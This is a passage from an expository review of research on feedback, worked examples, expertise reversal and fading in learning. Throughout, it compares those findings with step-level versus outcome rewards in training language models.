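Research on movement skills raised a similar worry. Schooler and Anderson cite a 1989 study by Schmidt and colleagues, in which people performed better during practice when feedback came sooner, but worse once the feedback stopped. Schmidt and colleagues explained this with the guidance hypothesis: feedback steers people toward the right movement during practice, but they come to rely on it and don't learn to detect and correct their own errors.

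Winstein and Schmidt reported a related result in *Reduced Frequency of Knowledge of Results Enhances Motor Skill Learning* (1990). People practiced moving a lever in a set pattern. Some saw how far off they were after every attempt, and others after only half of their attempts, mostly early in practice. On a retention test the next day, the group that got less feedback was more accurate. For years, coaches and therapists could take this as advice to withhold some feedback.

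The evidence now looks much weaker. McKay and colleagues combined the experiments on this question in *Meta-analysis of the reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning and performance* (2022) and found no reliable advantage for less frequent feedback. Many experiments in this field are small, and small experiments often produce striking results that later ones fail to repeat. Schooler and Anderson's results, which come from 32 participants, call for the same caution.

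Even where the guidance hypothesis holds for people, it has no obvious counterpart in reinforcement learning with process rewards. The reward model normally scores the steps after the model has finished its solution, so the scores can't interrupt the attempt. They also don't appear in the text the model reads while it works, so it can't wait for them before continuing. However, the model can use a hint in the problem text during the attempt, and may do worse when the hint is removed.

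Koedinger and colleagues found that many students skip the explanations in a tutoring program and click through to the hint that gives the next step. Some also enter numbers in order until one works. This "gaming" is associated with poorer learning but may not cause it. When the researchers added an animated character that looked displeased at gaming and assigned extra exercises, the share of students seen gaming fell from 33% to 18%, a difference that was only marginally reliable. The class learned no more than before.

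A chatbot that solves the whole problem makes this much easier. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues tested what happens when students practice with one and then lose it. Nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school took part during ordinary mathematics lessons. After a teacher reviewed a topic, some students practiced with only their books and notes. Others also had a chatbot based on GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, and could ask it for anything, including the answer. A third group had a version instructed to give hints but not the answer. Everyone then took an exam without help.

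During practice, the unrestricted chatbot raised scores by 48% and the hint-giving version raised them by 127%. On the exam, students who had used the unrestricted chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practiced without a chatbot. Students who had used the hint-giving version scored about the same as those who had practiced without one.

The restriction on answers may not be the only reason the hint-giving version avoided the harm. That version also had the correct solution to each problem and teachers' notes on common mistakes, while the unrestricted one often got the mathematics wrong. But errors alone would not explain why students with the unrestricted version did so much better in practice and then worse on the exam. Many had asked for the answer, which let them finish an exercise without doing the work that the exam would require. Students who had used the unrestricted version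 did not think they had learned less than the others.

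## Children solving equations with feedback on the answer or the strategy

In most of the tutoring experiments, feedback on steps came with hints or explanations. *The Effects of Feedback During Exploratory Mathematics Problem Solving* (Fyfe, Rittle-Johnson and DeCaro, 2012) made a simpler comparison between telling a child whether her answer was right and telling her whether her method was right.

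The researchers worked one-on-one with second- and third-graders on equations like the one Ana, Ben and Cara faced. Each child tried 12 problems without first learning how to solve them. Nine had addition on both sides of the equal sign, such as 3 + 7 = __ + 6 or 5 + 3 + 9 = 5 + __. The other three were easier, such as 9 = 6 + __. They randomly assigned each child to strategy feedback, answer feedback or no feedback.

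Fyfe and Rittle-Johnson ran the experiment twice and give the exact wording of the feedback for the second version. After a mistake, children heard "Good try, but that is not a correct way to solve the problem" if the feedback was on their strategy, or "Good try, but you did not get the right answer" if it was on their answer. The experimenter also repeated what the child had said, so Ana would have heard either that adding all the numbers was not a correct way to solve the problem or that 15 was not the correct answer.

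All the children then had a short lesson on what the equal sign means. The experimenter explained that the two sides of an equation are equal, using examples such as 3 + 4 = 3 + 4, but did not teach the children how to find a missing number.

Children took a test before the session, another right after the lesson and a third about two weeks later. In the second experiment, they also took a short test just before the lesson. The main tests had eight equations to solve, which measured procedural knowledge, and ten questions that measured conceptual knowledge, for example by asking what the equal sign means or whether 3 = 3 is true. Children got credit for an equation if they used a correct method or, when the method was unclear, if their answer was within one of the correct answer, so Ben's 8 would have counted as correct.

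### Feedback helped some children and held others back

The first experiment had 87 children and the second had 95. In both, the two kinds of feedback produced no reliable difference in procedural knowledge. The comparison between feedback and no feedback came out in opposite directions, depending on how many equations the children could solve beforehand:

| Experiment | Children's prior knowledge | Score with feedback | Score without feedback |
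|---|---|---|---|
| First | Lower | 34% | 20% |
| First | Higher | 49% | 66% |
| Second | Lower | 33% | 20% |
| Second | Higher | 28% | 50% |

The researchers mainly tested whether the effect of feedback changes with prior knowledge, which is called an interaction. The interaction was statistically reliable in both experiments, though the evidence in the first was weaker when they looked at each half of the children separately. In the second experiment, the interaction had a p-value of 0.03, which means that chance alone would produce a pattern at least this strong about 3% of the time. The p-value was 0.05 for the benefit to children who knew less and 0.007 for the harm to those who knew more.

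Before the first experiment, the researchers expected feedback to help the more knowledgeable children less, but not to harm them. An unexpected result in a small study is often a fluke, so it matters that they found the harm again in a second experiment with new children. But only 31 of those children worked without feedback, roughly 15 in each half.

The children who "knew more" were also far from expert. The researchers had split each sample at the middle score, and before the session most of the upper half had used a correct method on fewer than 40% of the equations. They had some idea of how to solve these problems but did not apply it consistently.

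In the first experiment, children who had received answer feedback did better on the conceptual questions than those who had received strategy feedback. This was the only advantage of answer feedback, and it did not appear in the second experiment. In that experiment, the average conceptual score was 19% before the session, 21% after the 12 problems and 50% after the lesson, so most of the improvement seems to have come from the lesson.

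### Why the two kinds of feedback gave similar results

The children in the two groups heard nearly the same feedback, so these results are weak evidence that feedback on a method is worth no more than feedback on an answer. The answer and the method differed in correctness on only 3 to 4% of trials. Over 12 problems, that is less than half a problem per child, so a typical child would have received the same 12 verdicts in either group.

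The two kinds of feedback differ only when a child makes a slip while using a good method, as Ben did, or gets a right answer from a bad one, as Cara did. Because the 12 problems varied, answer feedback would soon have shown a child that a rule like hers was wrong. We therefore can't tell from the experiments which kind of feedback is better when the answer is a poor sign of whether the method is right.

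In the first experiment, only the children who got feedback on their answers were given the correct answers, and this may also have made a difference. A child who knows that the blank in 3 + 4 + 5 = 3 + __ is 9 can look for the reason, and may notice that both sides then equal 12. This could explain the advantage on conceptual questions, which disappeared when the researchers stopped giving the answer.

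In the first experiment, all the children had to describe how they had solved each problem, so even those with answer feedback were thinking about their methods. In the second, only the strategy-feedback group had to describe their methods. The two kinds of feedback still gave similar results, which suggests that having all the children describe their methods had not hidden a difference in the first experiment.

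The same issue arises in training models, where Uesato and colleagues also found that the two kinds of supervision led to nearly equal accuracy on final answers. Before paying for step labels, a developer could check a sample of solutions to see how often right answers come with sound reasoning. If they nearly always do, a single judgment of the whole method adds little. Labels on each step could still help because they show where a solution went wrong, which the strategy feedback in these experiments did not do.

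### A task where the answer reveals little about the method

Strategy feedback did better in an experiment by Luwel and Verschaffel (2008), in *Analysing Strategy Use in Terms of the Four Parameters of Strategic Competence*. They showed 120 Greek pupils in their first year of secondary school a grid of 49 squares, some of them filled with green blocks, and asked how many blocks there were. Pupils could add up the blocks or count the empty squares and subtract from 49. With 40 blocks, both methods give the right answer, but subtraction is much faster because it means counting only nine squares.

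Half the pupils were told how far their count was from the true number (answer feedback). The others were told whether they had chosen the more suitable method (strategy feedback). The researchers judged suitability from an earlier session in which each pupil had used both methods.

The pupils had low, average or high IQ scores. Before practice, none of the low group, half of the average group and nearly all of the high group used subtraction when they had a choice. During practice, every pupil in the low and average groups who received strategy feedback used it. Among those who received answer feedback, 60% of the low group and 55% of the average group did. On a later test, all the pupils who had received strategy feedback still used subtraction, compared with 70% of the low group and 80% of the average group who had received answer feedback.

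A pupil who carefully counts 40 blocks one by one gets the right answer, so only strategy feedback gives her a reason to change her method. This fits the idea that the two kinds of feedback have different effects when the correctness of the answer doesn't match the quality of the method.

However, the result probably overstates how much a verdict on a method can help elsewhere. With only two methods to choose from, a pupil who hears that she chose the wrong one knows which to use next. When Ana hears "not a correct way", she can rule out one method but still has to find another. The measure also favored strategy feedback, because the researchers counted how often pupils used the method the feedback recommended.

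### Teaching some of the children a method first

Children who know more about equations may also be more confident or motivated, which could change how they react to feedback. *Feedback Both Helps and Hinders Learning* (Fyfe and Rittle-Johnson, 2015) separated prior knowledge from these differences by selecting 108 children who could not solve any of four test equations and giving a random half of them some knowledge of equations.

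These children learned to add up one side of the equation and then count up from the number on the other side until the totals matched. They practiced until they had solved an equation correctly on their own. The other children spent the time deciding which of two boxes held the larger total. All the children then tried the usual 12 problems. Half heard whether each answer was right, and the rest got no feedback. They took the test after a short break, with no lesson in between.

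| Group | Problems solved with a correct method during practice | Score on the equations in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Not taught, no feedback | 9% | 18% |
| Not taught, feedback | 30% | 50% |
| Taught, no feedback | 90% | 81% |
| Taught, feedback | 77% | 62% |

Feedback raised scores by 32 points among children who had not been taught the method and lowered them by 19 among those who had. Because children were randomly assigned to learn the method, this is much stronger evidence than the earlier experiments provided that prior knowledge itself changes the effect of feedback. Feedback also removed most of the benefit of being taught, and among children who received it, those who had learned the method did not score reliably higher than those who had not.

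The researchers also planned a test two weeks later, but too few children took it on time to give a usable result. The 2012 experiments did find that the harm lasted two weeks. *Mathematics Practice without Feedback* (2017) also reports a lasting effect, this time in ordinary classrooms. The researchers taught 243 children a method and then had them practice in small groups. Children who received feedback after each problem did best during practice, but on a test a week later, more of those who had practiced without feedback had mastered the problems. As with the high-school students who practiced with a chatbot, performance during practice was a poor guide to what the children had learned.

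### Why feedback helped beginners

Feedback probably helps beginners because children like Ana have no reason to doubt their method until someone tells them that the answer is wrong. Of the children who were taught no method and got no feedback, 41% used the same wrong method on all nine of the harder problems, and nobody in the other three groups did. With feedback, the untaught children tried more methods and found an average of one correct method each, compared with 0.4 without it.

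Being told they were wrong helped the children here because they responded by trying something new. Outcome rewards don't prompt a model to do the same when it fails every attempt at a problem.

### Why feedback might do harm

The harm to children who already had a method is harder to explain. One possible explanation is that if Ben uses a good method but makes a slip and hears that his answer is wrong, he may give up the method. But such mismatches between method and answer made up only 6% of trials in the 2015 experiment, and the results held when the researchers left out the 12 children who had experienced more than one. Strategy feedback also held back the more knowledgeable children in the 2012 experiments, even though Ben would have heard that his method was right.

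Perhaps feedback makes children switch methods too readily, even when they have a good one. Children who received feedback tried a greater variety of wrong methods. Among children who had been taught, those who received feedback used a correct method less often than those who didn't (77% against 90%), although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. A child who has tried several wrong methods may be more likely to fall back on one during the test.

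In a second experiment, Fyfe and Rittle-Johnson taught all the children a method. The final analysis included 95 children. Some received no feedback, some learned the correct answer after each problem, and others got all their feedback at the end. If the harm came only from switching methods during practice, feedback at the end should have caused no harm.

Feedback at the end appeared to do as much harm as immediate feedback. Average scores on the equations were 83% without feedback, 78% with immediate feedback and 71% with feedback at the end. Many children solved every equation, so the researchers compared the odds of a perfect score, which were reliably lower in both feedback groups. On the conceptual questions, the groups scored 53%, 41% and 40%, in the same order.

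The result for feedback at the end is less convincing than it looks. Before they received any feedback, children in that group used about twice as many different wrong methods while solving the problems as children in the no-feedback group (0.8 against 0.4 on average), so feedback can hardly have caused this difference. The group may have been a little weaker to begin with, which would explain some of its lower scores.

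Another explanation is that feedback takes up working memory. A child who has just solved a problem with a method she trusts learns little from hearing that she is right, but she still has to process it. This would explain why feedback harms only children who already know something. But the children's own ratings don't support this explanation. Feedback made the task feel harder for the untaught children, who benefited from it, but not for those who had been taught. Ratings by eight-year-olds are a rough measure, so this is only weak evidence against the idea.

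The harm might also come from how children feel about being judged. A child who has just learned a method expects to do well, so being told she is wrong may shake her confidence in the method, whereas a beginner can put the error down to not having been taught. The researchers asked children whether the task had made them feel smart or not smart, and good or not good at solving the problems. The answers did not differ reliably between groups, but 82% of the children chose the positive option every time, so the questions could have missed a real effect.

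Better evidence comes from Fyfe's dissertation, *Is that correct?*, which describes the two experiments from the 2015 article and two more. Feedback again did harm in a classroom. In the last experiment, a computer gave the feedback without the experimenter's involvement. Children who received this feedback did better than those who did not. All the children in this experiment had first learned a correct method, as had the children whom feedback harmed earlier.

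This doesn't fit well with the working-memory explanation, because a message that tells a child what she already knows should be just as distracting on a screen as from an adult. It fits better with the idea that children were reacting to the person judging them, as Kluger and DeNisi's theory would predict. But these were separate experiments with different children. A firmer test would randomly assign children to get the same feedback from a person or a computer.

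### Older students and fuller feedback

Krause and Stark's *Too Much of a Good Thing?* describes an experiment in which feedback from a computer had mixed effects on university students. The 137 students, most studying education or psychology, used a program to learn about correlation, a statistical measure of how closely two quantities vary together. Some worked alone and others in pairs. They all saw worked examples after attempting each task. Those in the feedback groups also took six short tests, and the program showed them whether each answer was right and why.

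Students working alone averaged 14.5 out of 20 on the final test with the extra tests and feedback, and 10.3 without. Students with feedback also spent about half an hour longer on the program, but their advantage remained after the researchers allowed for study time. The researchers could not separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of taking six more tests.

Fyfe and Rittle-Johnson cite a 2009 article by Krause, Stark and Mandl as evidence that students with more prior knowledge did just as well without feedback. But Krause and Stark, describing what appears to be the same experiment, report substantial gains from feedback for both stronger and weaker students. They found that the stronger students' motivation suffered. Those who worked alone with feedback rated their competence at 4.0 out of 6, compared with 5.0 for those without it, and reported making less effort. Krause and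 Stark suggest that so much help may have made the work too easy or left students feeling spoon-fed.

The feedback in this experiment explained each answer, so even students who answered correctly could learn from it. The children solving equations were told only whether they were right and, at most, what the correct answer was. So a learner who already has a method may still benefit from feedback that adds to what she knows.

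Fyfe and Rittle-Johnson interpret their results as expertise reversal, the finding that guidance that helps beginners can stop helping more advanced learners or even harm them. Researchers often attribute this to the effort of processing information that a learner no longer needs, and much of the evidence for expertise reversal comes from worked examples. If the children were instead reacting to the adult beside them, their results show a similar pattern but have a different cause.

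## Worked solutions that help beginners and hold back advanced learners

Unlike feedback, a worked example contains no judgment of the learner. So if advanced students learn less from worked examples than from solving problems, being judged can't be the reason.

When this research began, the standard advice was to practice. *Learning from Examples* (Atkinson, Derry and colleagues, 2000) quotes a mathematics educator who wrote in 1959 that the best way to teach children to solve problems is to give them "lots of problems to solve". *The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving in Learning Algebra* (Sweller and Cooper, 1985) challenged this advice with five experiments on rearranging equations. In this type of exercise, a student might solve c(a + b) = f for a by dividing both sides by c, which gives a + b = f/c, and then subtracting b.

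The first experiment compared experienced students with beginners. University students and older pupils were better than younger pupils at remembering equations and at telling apart equations that look alike but need different solutions. Sweller and Cooper concluded that skill in algebra depends on a large store of familiar patterns, each linked to a method of solution. Psychologists call these patterns schemas.

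The other four experiments tested whether worked examples help students build schemas faster. Students in the worked-example groups studied a solved problem and then solved a similar one. The comparison students solved problems in the usual way. Manson and Ayres explain that Sweller and Cooper alternated studying with solving because they thought students would lose motivation if they never solved anything.

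Studying an example took much less time than solving a problem, and students who had studied examples later solved similar problems faster and with fewer errors. In the fifth experiment, both groups had the same study time. According to Andy Matuschak's notes on the paper, the students who had studied examples took about half as long on similar test problems and made a fifth as many errors.

But they did better only on problems with the same structure as the ones they had studied. Even a modest change removed the advantage, so the experiments showed near transfer and no far transfer. Sweller and Cooper thought that students might need a lot of practice on a wider range of problems before they could work out general rules.

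Unaided practice seems to teach beginners little because they spend it searching for solutions. Atkinson and colleagues describe laboratory studies in which students given only exercises tended to use trial and error, while those who had first seen worked examples often used more efficient methods and paid more attention to the structure of the problem.

A worked example can lose its advantage if it is badly laid out. In a 1988 experiment by Tarmizi and Sweller, students studied geometry examples with a diagram in one place and the explanation in another. They did no better than students who had solved problems, and they were slower on the test. When the researchers moved the explanations into the diagram, the examples again worked better than problem solving. A student therefore needs both information and enough mental capacity left to use it.

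Practice without help is also a weak comparison for worked examples. Schwonke and colleagues (2009), in *The worked-example effect*, used a stronger one, a tutoring program of the kind Anderson's group developed, which responds to each step. They compared the standard program with a version that added worked examples and gradually removed the worked steps. In the first of two experiments, students with the examples learned about as much in less time, and the second experiment again found a gain in efficiency. For students who already get feedback on each step, then, worked examples may mainly save time.

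### Following trainees as they gained skill

In *When Problem Solving Is Superior to Studying Worked Examples*, Kalyuga, Chandler, Tuovinen and Sweller (2001) followed apprentices in mechanical trades to find out whether worked examples keep their advantage. Some apprentices studied a series of worked examples and others solved problems.

The apprentices were learning about relay circuits, in which electrically operated switches control a machine. In the first experiment they wrote programs for these circuits, and in the second they wrote switching equations, which describe a circuit in symbols. For example, if a lamp lights only when switch A is closed and at least one of switches B and C is closed, the equation is A × (B + C).

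*Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* (Kalyuga, 2007) describes the design that this study shared with several others. The researchers compared two teaching methods among beginners, measuring both performance and mental effort. Everyone then had the same intensive training over the following weeks, and the researchers repeated the comparison as skill increased. Because the researchers followed the same people throughout, the results don't depend on comparing beginners with a different and perhaps abler group of experts.

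The table shows how the effects changed. A positive number favors the group with more help.

| Study | More help | Less help | Effect for beginners (d) | Effect after training (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Wiring diagram with explanations in it | Diagram alone | 1.67 | −0.44 |
| 2000 | Animated diagram with spoken explanations | Diagram alone | 1.18 | −0.62 |
| 2001, relay programs | Worked examples | Solving problems | 0.90 | 0.23 |
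| 2001, switching equations | Worked examples | Solving problems | −0.26 | −0.75 |
| 2001, a companion study on switching equations | Worked examples | Designing circuits and writing their equations | 0.69 | −0.33 |

The apprentices' results show less of a reversal than the phrase "expertise reversal" suggests. In the experiment on relay programs, the advantage of worked examples shrank from 0.90 to 0.23 but did not become a disadvantage. In the experiment on switching equations, worked examples had no clear advantage at first, because the trainees already knew something about the subject. After training, solving problems was clearly better for the more complex circuits. Neither experiment shows the same method first helping a group of trainees and then holding them back, but the companion study and the two studies with diagrams do.

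All of these experiments were small. The two with apprentices each had 24 trainees, about a dozen per group, and with groups that small an effect size can easily be off by 0.8 in either direction. The consistent direction of change across the five rows is more convincing than any single number.

The tasks also became harder from stage to stage as the trainees gained skill. The added difficulty probably doesn't explain why the benefit of guidance fell, because harder tasks should increase the need for guidance.

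### The cognitive-load explanation

Cognitive load theory attributes the change to long-term memory, which makes up for the limits of working memory. Long-term memory has no practical limit, and a schema stored there can combine many details into a single item. An experienced student sees c(a + b) = f as one familiar pattern, while a beginner sees separate letters, brackets and operations.

Without a schema, a beginner has to search for a solution unless she is given a worked example. She keeps the goal in mind, tries a step, checks whether she is any closer and tries another. She may reach the answer and still learn little, because the search used up the mental capacity she needed to notice the pattern.

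An advanced student can get the same guidance from memory. When she reads the example, she has to match each line with the step she would have taken. If she would have divided by c but the example multiplies out the brackets, she also has to work out why both methods are right. According to the theory, this extra work takes up working memory that she could have used to learn something new, so the example increases her mental load even though it reduces a beginner's.

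Kalyuga thinks extra material holds back advanced learners most when they can't avoid it. An experiment by Yeung and colleagues, described in Kalyuga's review, fits this. Students read a text with definitions of difficult words either directly above the words or in a glossary at the end. Fifth-graders understood the text better with the definitions above the words (d = 0.30), while university students did better with the glossary (d = 0.53), which is easier to ignore than definitions in the middle of the text.

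How advanced a learner is depends on the task. Lee and colleagues had middle-school students use a computer simulation of a gas. One version showed temperature, pressure and volume only as words and numbers, and another added pictures, such as a burner for temperature. When students had to consider two of these quantities at a time, the pictures helped those who knew little science and hindered those who knew more. When they had to consider all three at once, the pictures helped both groups. A student may therefore need no guidance on one problem but benefit from it on a harder one in the same lesson.

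Most of the direct evidence about mental load comes from people's own ratings. In the 2001 study, inexperienced apprentices who studied worked examples reported less mental effort than those who solved problems. In the 1998 study, trained participants rated the diagram easier to process without the explanations. These ratings fit the theory, but the LISP Tutor experiments showed that people are not always good judges of their own learning.

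Cognitive load theory can also be hard to test. It distinguishes effort that contributes to learning from effort that gets in the way, and Kalyuga acknowledges that the same activity may be useful effort for one student and wasted for another. Unless researchers decide in advance which kind of effort a task will produce, they can explain almost any result by classifying the effort afterward.

### Boredom and missed practice

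Advanced learners might do worse with more help because it lowers their motivation, rather than because it overloads their memory. *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, a Learning and the Brain article for teachers, describes this explanation in discussing *A cornerstone of adaptivity*, a 2025 meta-analysis of expertise reversal by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod. People are more motivated when they feel competent and free to make their own choices. Help makes a beginner feel more competent, but a student who could have managed alone may feel bored and constrained. In Krause and Stark's experiment on correlation, too, the stronger students reported less effort when they received feedback.

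Kalyuga points out that excessive load can itself discourage learners, so the two explanations are compatible. Researchers could separate them by giving advanced learners help that they are free to skip. If the problem is a loss of control, having the choice should reduce the harm even among those who read the help. If the problem is excessive load, reading it should still hinder their learning.

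Advanced learners may also need more practice. Atkinson and colleagues draw on a theory by Anderson and two co-authors in which people first solve problems by comparing them with examples they remember, and then form rules they can put into words. With long practice, they become fast and accurate without thinking about the rules, and eventually they remember many solutions outright. Examples help most at the start, because reading another solution does little to make a learner faster. On this view, worked examples hold advanced learners back only by taking up time they could better use to solve problems.

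This could explain the results for the apprentices, where one group studied solutions while the other solved problems. It explains the diagram and glossary results less well. Trained participants did better with diagrams that had no explanation, even though removing the explanation gave them no more problems to solve. The load explanation also fits these cases, although practice may still account for part of the effect of worked examples.

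In experiments by Cooper and colleagues, some students studied worked-out procedures for using a spreadsheet, while others imagined carrying them out. Beginners learned more by studying, and students with some prior knowledge learned more by imagining. Kalyuga suggests that the extra practice the more knowledgeable students got from imagining the procedures also helped them.

Another possibility is that people with more knowledge think harder when a text leaves gaps for them to fill. McNamara and colleagues found in 1996 that readers who knew the subject did better on questions requiring inference or problem solving after reading a version with fewer explanations. They attributed this to more active reading. Kalyuga objects that experts in similar experiments rated the shorter versions as less demanding, though working to fill gaps should have made them feel more demanding. But those ratings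 came from different people reading different texts, so they don't rule out active reading as the explanation for the 1996 result.

### The evidence from 60 studies

Tetzlaff and colleagues combined 176 effects from 60 experimental studies, with 5,924 participants in total according to Malamed's *Novice Versus Expert Design Strategies*. Learners with little prior knowledge did better with more help (an average effect size of 0.505), while those with more prior knowledge did better with less help (0.428).

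The pattern was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities. Few of the studies took place in primary schools, so the averages are weak evidence about children like those in Fyfe and Rittle-Johnson's experiments.

Malamed also reports that giving beginners help had a larger effect than withholding it from experts. A teacher who can't tell how much a student knows should therefore lean toward helping. But the two average effects are fairly close, so this advice matters less when most of a class is already advanced.

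The true effects may be smaller than these averages if researchers were more likely to publish striking results. In Kalyuga's earlier review, four of the six comparisons with more than 100 participants showed a gap of 0.7 or less between the effects for novices and experts, while most of the smaller comparisons showed a gap above 1. We would expect this pattern if small studies with weak results tended to stay unpublished. But six comparisons are few, and one of them, the gas simulation, had the biggest gap of all, at 2.99.

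"High prior knowledge" also means different things in different studies. Some compared schoolchildren with university students, while others split a single class at its median score. An advanced learner in one study might have counted as a beginner in another, so teachers can't tell from the averages when to withdraw help.

### Useless help and harmful help

Help can become less useful as learners know more without becoming harmful. In a study by Shapiro, interactive overviews of a text about animals and ecology had an effect of 1.17 for students who knew little about the subject and 0.38 for those who knew more. The more knowledgeable students benefited less, but there is no sign that the overviews held those students back.

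Reviews can blur this difference. Kalyuga's table lists the effect for novices minus the effect for experts, which is 0.79 for Shapiro's overviews and 0.70 for an experiment on electrical circuits by Reisslein and colleagues. But in the circuits experiment, students with more prior knowledge did worse when a worked example came before each practice problem than when it came after (d = −0.37). Gaps of similar size can therefore mean either that experts need help less or that it sets them back, and telling which requires looking at the experts' results separately.

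A negative effect in a single study may be due to chance. Tuovinen and Sweller compared worked examples with free exploration in lessons on a database program. The effect for more knowledgeable students was −0.31, but there were only 15 of them, and the difference between those who got worked examples and those who explored was not reliable. The meta-analysis average of −0.428 is better evidence that help can do harm.

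Harm here means that the advanced learners learned less than similar learners who had less help, not that they got worse at the task.

If the help is merely useless to advanced students, it only takes them a little time to read, so a teacher can leave it in for the students who still need it. If it harms their learning, she has to withdraw it as students improve, commonly by fading.

### What this implies for rewarding steps

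These studies vary how much guidance learners receive and do not test whether feedback should cover each step or only the answer. A worked example shows the correct steps, usually before the learner tries a problem, whereas a process reward scores steps that a model has already written. For a model, the nearest equivalent of a worked example is a full or partial solution in its training text or prompt.

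The experiment on electrical circuits in *Encountering the expertise reversal effect with a computer-based environment* (Reisslein, Atkinson and colleagues, 2006) separates guidance from feedback especially well. The researchers taught 185 students in introductory engineering courses. In one exercise, an aquarium pump and a light, with resistances of 20 and 40 ohms, are connected in parallel to a 5-volt battery. The student calculates the two currents (0.25 and 0.125 amperes), adds them to get 0.375 amperes, and divides 5 volts by that sum to find the circuit's total resistance, about 13.3 ohms.

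In one experiment, some students saw a worked example before each practice problem, and others saw it afterward. A third group received examples with more and more steps left blank. Every student had 12 steps to fill in, and after each attempt the program showed the correct step. Students with little prior knowledge did better when the example came first (d = 0.33), while those with more did better when the problem came first. Because all the students received step feedback, this result gives no reason to think that such feedback itself becomes harmful as learners improve.

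The results for beginners may be more relevant to process supervision. Any learner that rarely finds a solution wastes effort searching for one, however large its memory. In Zhang and colleagues' calculation, a learner that guessed blindly needed far fewer attempts once it knew where its errors were. Information about steps therefore probably helps most while a model seldom reaches a right answer. Once the model often succeeds, outcome rewards can provide much more information, and step labels may add less.

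The proposed reasons why worked solutions hold back advanced learners apply less easily to process rewards. A model trained with process rewards is not given a second solution to read and reconcile with its own, and it loses no practice because it still produces the whole solution itself. Step labels for an advanced model could therefore stop being worth their price without making it learn any less.

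Testing the apprentices on relay programs at the start would have shown a large benefit from worked examples, but testing them after training would have shown hardly any. A developer who compares process and outcome supervision only once during training could be similarly misled. It would be better to repeat the comparison as the model improves and to include problems with new structures, since the algebra students' large gains did not extend to those.

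## Removing worked steps one at a time

Sweller and Cooper paired each worked example with a similar problem, so students read one full solution and then had to write the next one themselves. Fading makes this change more gradual by leaving one more step out of each new example.

Renkl, Atkinson and Maier (2000), in *From Studying Examples to Solving Problems*, tested fading with problems such as this one. Jonathan blurs 40% of his photos and, independently, forgets the flash on 10% of them. What is the chance that a photo picked at random is flawless? One way to solve it takes three steps:

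1. The chance that the photo is sharp is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.
2. The chance that he remembered the flash is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.
3. The chance of both is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54.

The student first reads the full solution. The next three problems have the same structure but new stories and numbers, and she has to supply more of the solution each time. In backward fading the last step disappears first, so on the second problem she only has to multiply. In forward fading the first step disappears first, so on the second problem she has to begin the solution herself and then reads the rest.

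| Problem | Steps to supply, backward fading | Steps to supply, forward fading | Steps to supply, example-problem pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None | None |
| 2 | Step 3 | Step 1 | All three |
| 3 | Steps 2 and 3 | Steps 1 and 2 | None |
| 4 | All three | All three | All three |

Students complete six steps in total under each schedule, so no group gets more practice than another. In the experiments, every group also saw the correct solution after each attempt, so fading changed the guidance but not the feedback.

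Example-problem pairs are a strong baseline. In 1993, Trafton and Reiser found that students did better on new problems after six such pairs than after six examples followed by six problems.

### Gains on similar problems only

The first study took place in two ninth-grade physics classes in the lowest track of the German school system. Pupils calculated the cost of running electrical devices. One class of 20 used backward fading, and the other, of 15, used example-problem pairs. In the second study, 54 psychology students at an American university learned probability from a computer program. The researchers randomly assigned them to forward fading or example-problem pairs.

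| Study | Type of problem in the test | Fading | Example-problem pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classroom | Near transfer | 79% | 62% |
| Classroom | Far transfer | 36% | 21% |
| Laboratory | Near transfer | 54% | 44% |
| Laboratory | Far transfer | 39% | 43% |

Both differences in near transfer were statistically reliable after the researchers controlled for prior knowledge. The effect sizes were about 0.65 in the classroom and 0.30 in the laboratory. Neither difference in far transfer was reliable.

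The classroom result is larger but deserves less weight. The pupils stayed in their existing classes, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Maier, one of the researchers, taught both classes and knew which one the team expected to do better.

Two of the test problems suggest why students might improve only on similar problems. In the first, a baker's assistant forgets the salt in 30% of the rolls and, independently, burns 40%. A student who has learned to subtract each number from 1 and then multiply correctly finds the chance of an edible roll, 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. In the second, a traffic light is green 70% of the time, and a driver passes it twice a day. For the chance that it is green in the morning but not in the evening, the same routine gives 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, but the correct answer is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. To solve this problem, the student has to understand that subtracting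 from 1 gives the chance that something does not happen.

### Fewer errors during practice

In the laboratory study, students with fading got 66% of the steps they supplied right, compared with 52% for students with pairs. When Renkl and colleagues compared students who had got the same share of steps right, the advantage of fading in near transfer almost disappeared. They concluded that fading improves scores by reducing errors during practice, an indirect effect that statisticians call mediation.

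But the researchers assigned students to fading and did not control how many errors they made. A student who understands the method will make fewer mistakes in practice and also do better on the test, even if the mistakes themselves do no harm. The mistakes may have done little harm, because these students saw the correct step after each one, and other research has largely found that people learn well from corrected errors.

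The two groups also practiced a different mix of steps. Students with forward fading solved the first step three times, the second twice and the third once, while students with example-problem pairs solved each step twice. If the first step was the easiest, students with fading would have made fewer errors even if they had learned no more. Controlling for errors would then remove too much of fading's advantage.

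Renkl and colleagues suspected that fading doesn't lead students to think harder about why each step works, which would explain the lack of far transfer. They did not measure this, and an earlier experiment by Stark suggests the opposite. Students who had to fill gaps in worked examples explained the solutions to themselves better than students with complete examples, and were better at applying the methods to new problems.

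### The order of removal and the reason for each step

The effect was larger in the classroom, with backward fading, than in the laboratory, with forward fading. That says little about which direction is better, because the pupils, the subject and the setting all differed too. In 2002, Renkl, Atkinson and two colleagues reported a direct comparison, which favored backward fading. One possible reason is that the first gap comes near the end of a solution, where the steps already on the page narrow down what is missing. With forward fading, the student has to start before she has seen any of the solution. (Xi and colleagues train language models on a similar backward schedule.)

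In *Transitioning From Studying Examples to Solving Problems*, Atkinson, Renkl and Merrill (2003) tried to improve far transfer by asking students to identify the principle behind each worked step. For the last step of the photo problem, a student would pick the rule for multiplying the probabilities of independent events. The program then showed the correct choice. In two experiments, fading with these prompts had medium to large effects on both near and far transfer and took no extra time.

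The prompts seem to help with or without fading. In the first experiment, they also helped students who were given example-problem pairs, and combining prompts with fading helped no more than their separate effects added together. A teacher who doesn't want to prepare partly solved examples could still ask students which principle each step uses.

Asking for explanations may be less useful when it replaces practice. In *Is Self-Explanation Worth the Time?*, McEldoon, Durkin and Rittle-Johnson (2012) compared self-explanation with additional practice and found only modest benefits from self-explanation, on some parts of the test.

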